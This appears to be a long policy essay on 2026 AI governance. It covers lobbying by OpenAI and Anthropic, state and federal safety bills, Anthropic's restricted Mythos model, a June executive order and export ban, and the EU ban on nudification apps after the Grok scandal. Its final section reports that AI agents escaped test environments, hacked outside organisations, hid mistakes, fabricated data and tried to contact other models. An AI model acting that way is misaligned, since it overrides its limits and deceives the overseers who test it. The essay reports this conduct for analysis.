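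Days later OpenAI said it had supported "independent audits" in Massachusetts. This is consistent with its opposition, because the two sides meant different things by outside checks. Under the Illinois approach, an auditor visits once a year, while the Massachusetts language would have had outsiders examine the models themselves, and more often.

### OpenAI's federal position

Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. When he testified again on 8 May 2025, the subject was competition with China. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that he hardly mentioned AI safety, after dozens of references to it two years earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quotes a summary in which Altman called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry.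 He told one senator that he did not think a federal agency needed to set technical standards, though it could help. He told another that some policy was good, but he had become more afraid of it going too far.

The politics in Washington had also changed. The House was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and thezvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to his audience. If so, the hearing is evidence against the argument that releasing capable products gives a developer influence it will use to promote safety. Altman had more standing than in 2023 and a deferential audience, but he argued for less oversight.

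By June 2026 OpenAI wanted federal law to require government evaluations of the most capable models. It supported preempting state frontier safety laws, but only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. In the meantime it promoted what it called "reverse federalism," in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned states against "policy creep" and against doing technical reviews that federal experts could do better. These positions explain much of OpenAI's conduct in Massachusetts, where the evaluations would have departed from the pattern set by Illinois.

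OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He wanted developers to be required to monitor their models for misalignment and to warn outside organisations whose systems their models had broken into. He also asked for shared standards for when development should slow or stop. These requests concern alignment and loss of control more directly than anything Altman asked of Congress in 2023, apart from tests for models that could copy themselves.

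Lehane also endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them. He attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements came too late to affect their wording. Newsom signed at least one, AB 1405, which sets up a public registry of AI auditors. IAPP noted that the bill did not require a shutdown mechanism like the one in SB 1047.

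Speaking for OpenAI, Lehane asked for mandatory tests and independent assessment, but he did not revive Altman's 2023 proposal for a licence that an agency could refuse. He wanted the rules to apply to a handful of well-funded laboratories, including OpenAI.

### Anthropic's framework and the bill it circulated

In 2024 Anthropic told California that detailed rules might make sense in two or three years, once the industry knew what worked. In June 2026 it proposed much stronger federal powers in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The government would be able to block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Developers would have to publish regular risk reports, engage an independent evaluator and secure their whole development environment. The rules would cover companies that trained models with more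 than 10²⁵ operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The framework named biological risks, cyber risks, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

Anthropic also said that Congress should preempt state law only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as this framework, and that even then states should keep their authority over matters such as child safety.

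On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same subjects covered by the state laws Anthropic had supported.

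The draft angered safety advocates. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic seemed more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether it could enforce them against everyone. He thought the company was offering to give up important state laws in return for transparency and little enforcement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that House members had introduced that summer. The draft gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules, and its emergency powers were narrower, but it was better on auditors' access to information.

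Bullock also suggested an innocent reason for the weak enforcement, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse broad emergency powers. The Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. That experience gives Anthropic both a reasonable fear of political interference and a private interest in narrow powers, and it is impossible to tell from the draft which motive was stronger.

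*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a response from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the draft translated the June framework for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said preemption should be "scalpel-like," and that the draft already left states free to legislate on children and whistleblowers and preserved their common law on liability. He promised to revise it so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. One reason for including preemption, he wrote, was that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass a safety law without it.

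That reason describes Congress fairly, but it doesn't address the complaint about strength. Anthropic had said that preemption should be traded for a very strong federal standard. Its critics argued that an opening offer should ask for that standard, because legislators would bargain it down.

Anthropic may also have held up a rival bill. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), sources said that a proposal from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk later relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. If the anonymous sources were right, Anthropic had an influence on the outcome that few companies have. Whether this served safety depends on whether Anthropic wanted stronger or weaker duties.

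### Political money

All of this influence could instead come from money. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic spent $720,000, modest sums for such prominent companies. Much larger amounts came later through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not donate to candidates or coordinate with them.

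OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. But its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna support Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation of AI. They also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. OpenAI says that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity and that it does not direct Leading the Future, but legislators may still worry about opposing the company.

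In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million company donation to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. It also paid for MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), a survey of 1,264 voters scheduled for release three days before the state Senate passed its bill.

Leading the Future did not exist when Wiener amended SB 1047 or when Newsom vetoed it, so its money could not have influenced either decision. But it had started by the time Newsom signed SB 53 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and the prospect of its spending could have influenced both laws. Anthropic's donation came after both laws and could have affected only what Congress and the states did later in 2026. Election spending also depends partly on the products, since a company or founder needs a valuable business to give away tens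 of millions of dollars.

### Passable laws or weaker duties

Anthropic's defenders can argue that its moderation made safety laws possible. A bill gains credibility when a company that would have to obey it calls the burden manageable, and scientists and campaigners cannot give that assurance. The modest law that followed, California's SB 53, also became a starting point for stronger ones. Terms.Law describes the roughly ten-month move from self-reporting in California to third-party audits in Illinois as a "ratchet". OpenAI had fought SB 53 but later asked for more than it required.

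Critics can reply that the developers gave their support in return for bills that imposed duties they had already accepted. Anthropic told California that safety plans were a reasonable burden, partly because it already had one. SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the laws that California and New York enacted did not. Anthropic had argued against broad enforcement before harm occurred, and two years later it wanted the government to be able to block a release. By then, legislators had built several laws around disclosure.

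The critics have the better account of how SB 1047 changed, because most of the concessions on enforcement weakened it and Newsom vetoed it anyway. Their account fits Massachusetts less well, because Anthropic asked for more frequent and intrusive checks there than the Senate had passed, against the wishes of its main competitors, and would have been subject to those checks itself. The checks would have burdened smaller frontier developers more, but the Senate's bill applied only to large ones.

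## Claude Mythos in 2026: a limited release, an executive order and an export ban

At the start of April 2026 the Trump administration had little interest in hearing from Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company a month earlier, and the White House had just published a plan that would leave AI developers largely alone. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding ways to break into computers, and gave it only to organisations it chose. Eight weeks later, after officials had consulted Anthropic and its rivals, President Trump signed an executive order on testing such models. Ten days later the administration forced Anthropic to switch off the model's successors.

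### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being allowed "all lawful use." On 27 February Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's models a supply-chain risk on 3 March. No American company had publicly received this label before, according to TAG24's *White House and Anthropic CEO hold "productive" meeting amid legal feud*, and officials usually reserve it for firms from hostile countries, such as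 China's Huawei.

Anthropic's position as a leading supplier had got its models into some of the government's most sensitive systems, but it did not persuade the Pentagon to accept two limits on the models' use. Anthropic put a large contract at risk by refusing to drop those limits, which is better evidence of its sincerity than testimony would be. However, the dispute was about what the government might do with an obedient model, not whether the model would reliably do what people intended.

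Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and it got opposite results. In March a federal judge in California blocked Trump's instruction that all agencies stop using Claude. On 27 August the California court also set aside one of the designations. The statute behind that designation covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary," and the court held that this did not describe a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. The judge called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

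On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that Anthropic did this by training restrictions into Claude. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). However, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

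The administration's general policy was also far from what Anthropic wanted. On 20 March the White House published a framework for AI legislation that aimed to place few restrictions on American companies so they could outpace Chinese rivals. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) noted one exception, a line about giving agencies the technical capacity to understand frontier models and their effect on national security.

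### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. These are flaws that an attacker can use to crash a system or take control of it. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

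Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before other developers had models with the same skills. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants would pay once the free use ran out, so Glasswing also gave Anthropic an early market for an expensive product.

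Some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy, according to Newsmax's *White House, Anthropic Discuss Risks of AI* (2026), and few outsiders could check Anthropic's claims because few had the model. But Anthropic had better evidence of danger than OpenAI had when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. It could name specific flaws that software maintainers had since fixed. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the details so that people could later confirm it had known about them in April.

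Outside opinion mostly supported Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison titled a blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser and a frequent critic of the company, said that people should always ask whether Anthropic was scaring them as a tactic, but that this time the danger was "more on the real side." The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and called it a "step up" over earlier systems. It reported that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, a narrower claim than Anthropic's. The repaired flaws are strong evidence that the model could find what experts had missed, but weaker evidence of how much damage an attacker could do with it to a well-defended network.

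### Bankers, the vice president and a White House visit

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026) notes that most of the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings. Even so, Bessent and Powell could hardly have arranged the meeting in response to news that came out the same day. Anthropic had been briefing officials privately, and they acted on what they learned.

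Vice President JD Vance also spoke to the heads of the leading AI companies by phone, but reports disagree about when, and there may have been two calls. CNA's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* relays a CNBC report that he and Bessent held the call a week before the announcement, and that participants included Amodei, Altman and the heads of two security companies. Gokmen (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal account of an April call that also included Elon Musk. It followed a White House briefing that had alarmed Vance, who worried that local governments were unprepared for attacks using such models. He told the executives, "We all need to work together on this." TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places the call in the week when Bloomberg revealed that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside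 vendor, which would put it after the announcement.

On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, at the White House. Two months earlier Trump had written that his administration would not do business with Anthropic again. After the meeting, a spokesperson called it "productive and constructive" and spoke of opportunities to collaborate. Trump was asked about the visit that day and said he had no idea whether it had taken place.

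Officials soon wanted to influence how Anthropic distributed the model. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, told Fox News that the government was taking every step it could to protect people, and that these steps included Anthropic's decision to hold the public release until officials had sorted everything out (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026, *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*). The administration later asked Anthropic to pause its plans to give access to more operators of critical infrastructure. It also put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge of the administration's response.

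### The order of 2 June

By May the White House had drafted an executive order and invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign it. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and passed on a worry from parts of the industry that voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China catch up. Lawfare, which published the essay, says that Rozenshtein, a law professor, now works at Anthropic. Trump told reporters that he disliked certain aspects of the order and did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead.

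Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June. It allowed the government up to 30 days to review a model before release, down from up to 90 in an earlier draft. Gold, in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, reported that several industry sources said many AI companies had preferred a shorter period. Little else seems to have changed in the final weeks, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May.

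The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer could then let the government examine such a model before giving it to other "trusted partners," and work with officials to choose those partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

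Its arrangements for early access closely resemble Project Glasswing.

| Question | Project Glasswing, April | Executive order, June |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a model needs special handling? | Anthropic | The director of the NSA, using a classified test |
| Who chooses the early users? | Anthropic | The developer and the government together |
| When does the government get the model? | By arrangement with Anthropic | Up to 30 days before other partners |
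| What do smaller institutions get? | Free use and donations for open-source projects | Federal help in obtaining security tools, for example for rural hospitals and community banks |
| Can a developer stay out? | Yes | Yes |

The resemblance is fair evidence that Anthropic influenced the order's drafting. So is the company's statement on 30 June that it had worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the order's approach, which would mean the work began within days of Amodei's visit. But Gold reports that several major companies dealt directly with the White House on the text, and that OpenAI had also been giving its most advanced models to selected companies and governments. No public record shows which company asked for which wording.

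The bar on compulsory licensing benefited all of them. Under this clause, the order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI. The draft had already disclaimed mandatory authority before Sacks made his call, so the clause was not a concession made to save the order. OpenAI and Microsoft praised the result. Anthropic, which favoured a power to block unsafe releases, got less than it wanted.

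Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* described the order as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach. The shift was legally modest, since a developer could ignore the review without penalty.

### Fable 5 and the export ban

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, and outside testers, including the American and British governments, helped it look for weaknesses.

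Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter.

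The reason was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to the host of *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration about it the day before the letter. Officials feared that hostile users could also bypass the safeguards and reach the model's most dangerous capabilities.

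Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws in question were minor and competitors' models could also find them. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair legal process. It later reported that every model it tried, including a much smaller one of its own, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

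If those tests are right, the ban was out of proportion to the danger that prompted it. But Anthropic's conduct in April helps explain the reaction. It had told officials that a model of this class was too dangerous to release, and two months later it sold the public a model of the same class and asked officials to trust the safeguards. Officials frightened by the April briefings had reason to take a report of a gap in those safeguards seriously, even if they lacked the expertise to judge its size.

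On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests.

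It had also agreed to a good deal more. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised the government:

- expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards
- Anthropic staff to work alongside government testers
- computing power for government testing and research
- prompt warning of serious gaps in its safeguards
- its reports on attackers, before publication

All of this went beyond the 30-day review in the order. Anthropic also had an incentive to settle because it had recently filed for a stock market listing. Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing. He also cited a Politico report that Amodei had refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

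The ban showed other developers that "voluntary" reviews might not be optional in practice. The June order did not create a licensing requirement, but it left the government's existing export powers intact. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, told Schneider that the review system was in practice "kind of mandatory." On 26 June OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models after talking to officials, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, and said that it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

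### Why the administration changed course

Fear of cyberattacks explains the government's behaviour best, because it accounts for both the order and the ban. Banks worried that an attack could stop them from sending money, and Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems helped draw the Treasury secretary into AI policy. Vance was concerned about attacks on towns and hospitals. Most of the June order deals with protecting computer systems, and the sections that do not concern frontier models would make sense as a response to an expected increase in hacking.

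That fear depended on the model's capability and on officials believing in it. Sacks distrusted Anthropic, but he did not need to take the company's word for the general trend. He argued that models that write better code will also find more flaws in code. His reasoning implies that another developer's model would have caused similar alarm before long.

The government's wish to use Mythos probably affected the tone of the April meeting more than the content of the order. GZERO Media suggested then that the White House had become friendlier because it wanted access to the model. By June the NSA was using the latest version, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* mentions the Pentagon's continued interest in the model despite its own blacklist. But the government did not act as if it mainly wanted the model. Other agencies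 were slow to get it, and on 10 June *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies' technology leaders had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain and use it. Two days later the export ban cut off the NSA as well.

The effect of Anthropic's restraint is the hardest to isolate. Withholding a product that customers would have paid for made the warning more believable, and the two months between April and June gave officials time to write an order before the public had the model. Glasswing also gave them a working example to copy. But Sacks did not cite the restraint when he explained why he believed the company, and Hassett spoke of it as if it were partly the government's achievement. The restraint also did little to make the government patient with Anthropic after the public release, since the ban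 came three days later.

Some federal action was likely even without Mythos. GZERO Media cited polls in which only a minority of voters viewed AI positively, and McGuire told it that opposing all regulation would soon become politically untenable. But without Mythos, an order like this one would probably have come later and might have focused less on computer security. McGuire credits the model with a "sea change" in Washington, and the contrast between the March framework and the June order supports his view.

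### Choosing who could prepare

Even people who had no doubts about the model could object to Project Glasswing, because a private company had decided which organisations could find their weaknesses before attackers did, with no published criteria and no outside oversight. Most countries had no organisation among the launch partners. One critic in an online discussion argued that a public body should make such choices, because a company that controls access to something states need for their defence has to make political judgements it has no authority to make.

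Gaps in access soon appeared. In April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian government networks and infrastructure, did not have the model. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve, which had helped warn the banks, went without it for at least three months. It is unclear whether this was because of Anthropic, the administration's quarrel with the company or the Fed's own caution. JPMorganChase, by contrast, was a launch partner, and at least some unauthorised users had gained access.

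Anthropic accepted part of the objection from the start, writing in April that an independent body might be the best place for such work in the medium term. The June order gave officials some of the choice, but only for developers who agreed, and it did not require anyone to publish the criteria. Official control also did not reliably protect defenders, since for two weeks in June the export ban kept Mythos 5 from the organisations that were using it to repair their systems. Nextgov quoted a security executive who said the controls restricted only those who "desperately need to test their systems and code," at a time when Chinese open models were starting to show similar skills.

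### Cyber risk and alignment

The order covers a model only if its cyber capabilities are advanced enough. It does not mention alignment or models escaping human control, which Biden's order had at least listed among the dangers. A model that deceived its developer but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review. The administration and the leading developers did not sign the White House Accord until September, after incidents in which AI systems themselves had misbehaved.

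Anthropic had framed the matter similarly. It argued for Glasswing by describing what criminals and hostile states might do with such a model, and discussed the model's own safety properties in a separate technical document. After the April meeting, its spokesperson listed "AI safety" as a shared priority alongside cybersecurity and America's lead in the AI race, while the White House spoke more vaguely of challenges in scaling the technology. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote when the controls ended, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the US Government." He was referring to agreement among officials, not AI alignment.

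The safeguards at issue in June also mainly protected against misuse. Anthropic promised the government staff and computing power that could support alignment work, but the company said they were for AI security.

The Pentagon case is more closely related to alignment, because it concerns whose intentions a model should follow when its developer and its user disagree. Under the appeals court's reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the product, whatever its reasons. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, warned the court in October that companies would hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any restriction it disliked.

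## Products that misbehaved: Grok, the agent incidents and the White House Accord

Mythos's capabilities brought Anthropic back into the White House, but other AI products got governments' attention in 2026 by failing. People used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress strangers in photographs. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' computers. The five companies seem to have kept much of their influence despite these failures, which suggests that influence does not depend on a reputation for care. On 29 September all five signed a safety agreement with President Trump, and the chief executive of one of them had circulated the draft.

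### Grok's image tool

Grok is the AI assistant on Musk's social network, X. Around the turn of the year, an update to its image-editing tools let users make sexual images of real people without their consent, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexually explicit images in eleven days, and another 20,000 depicting child sexual abuse (Eunews, 2026). X then announced measures to stop the images from spreading.

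The European Commission opened an inquiry into whether the company had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Several countries restricted access to X, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

Grok did what its users asked, so this was misuse and not a failure of alignment. Better safeguards would have prevented most of it.

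### How a ban got into EU law

The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, before the scandal, as a set of changes meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. Members of the European Parliament announced in mid-January that they would push for a ban on "nudification" apps, which make nude images of people from ordinary photographs. Two parliamentary committees added the ban to the Omnibus on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9. The full Parliament backed it by 569 to 45, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on the text on 7 May. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July. The ban has applied since 2 December.

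The order of events suggests that Grok caused the ban, or at least its timing. HWSW's Hungarian report *Leszámol az EU a szexizős deepfake-appokkal* says that sexual deepfakes were not on the negotiating agenda until the Grok affair. The ban's wording also fits the case. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers both systems made to create such images and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent them. A ban on purpose-built apps alone would have missed a general assistant like Grok.

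Several politicians also wanted credit for the ban. *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU*, a press release from the Greens/EFA group in Parliament, attributes it to the group's initiative. That is compatible with Grok having prompted the ban, since somebody had to turn the outrage into an amendment. The politicians were also lucky that the Commission had already reopened the AI Act. A separate law would probably have taken much longer than the four months between Parliament's announcement and the May deal.

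Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that on the first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. Attack of the Fanboy relays a warning that many national authorities lack the legal powers needed to enforce the ban. It also reports an objection from the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz that the law protects only people who can be identified from the image.

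xAI had not asked for any of this. Its product changed European law in a direction that added to its own duties, much as DeepSeek's R1 set off a debate in Washington that DeepSeek could not steer. The rest of the amending law was kinder to developers, because it gave companies up to 16 more months before the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply.

### xAI keeps its place in Washington

There is no public sign that xAI lost access to the American government because of the scandal. In April, Musk was on Vice President Vance's call about cyberattacks. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of his order on frontier models after David Sacks telephoned him. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also called, and that the three calls together were decisive. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump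 to back off an AI executive order* (2026) pointed out that they succeeded even though much of Trump's own political movement favoured regulating AI. Trump signed a similar order less than two weeks later, so Musk mainly helped to win a delay.

Musk's access came from his relationship with the president and from his other companies at least as much as from Grok, which may be why a scandal about Grok did not damage it. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow two uses of Claude, while xAI kept its access to the president even though Grok had generated large numbers of child abuse images. Two companies are thin evidence for a general rule, but the contrast suggests that this administration objected more to being refused than to a careless release.

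### Agents that left their test environments

In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, had gone out of control during a security test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Other developers made similar admissions over the following months. Infosecurity Magazine counted four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and noted a testing incident at Meta. Google also reported that its technology had escaped from a test.

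The fullest account of what went wrong at OpenAI is a New York Times investigation of 29 September, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took all such concerns seriously and recognised that it needed to move faster. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it saw the messages, so this part of its account does not depend on the employees' memory.

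The Times counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach organisations, including American government websites. Models also hid their mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet. Nobody had told the models to do any of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, blamed "very bad security" and careless training that had made the models prone to such behaviour. Better security addresses the first fault by keeping a model inside its test, while alignment work addresses the second by trying to produce a model that would not attack anyone if it got out.

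Much of this came out late. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone unnoticed at the time. Two months after the company's first disclosure, an independent group of engineers and researchers published new details of the Hugging Face attack, including that OpenAI's agents had tried to send messages to Claude. OpenAI had no formal policy on when to tell the public about a serious incident. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, told Axios in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that this was "the big issue" and that other developers had no such policy either. Outsiders therefore learned of the incidents mostly when the developers chose to report them. A company that looked harder and disclosed more would appear to have had more failures, so ranking developers by number of incidents is unreliable.

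OpenAI did suffer setbacks. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models after one of them got through new safeguards and onto the internet, and it then said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It imposed both setbacks on itself, after its own safeguards had failed. Investors did not abandon the company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, even as Altman put off a stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions."

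Officials continued to consult the developers. On 4 August the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others to review its confidential plan for testing models before release, and the companies that had just lost control of their models were among those that saw the draft. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) presented the meeting as following the incidents.

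### Four attempts in the Senate

The disclosures changed the mood in Congress. *'I'm not a doomer'*, a Reuters interview with Senator Mark Warner published in The Straits Times, described a sudden groundswell for federal intervention after OpenAI's July announcement. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that by mid-September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing three years earlier, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

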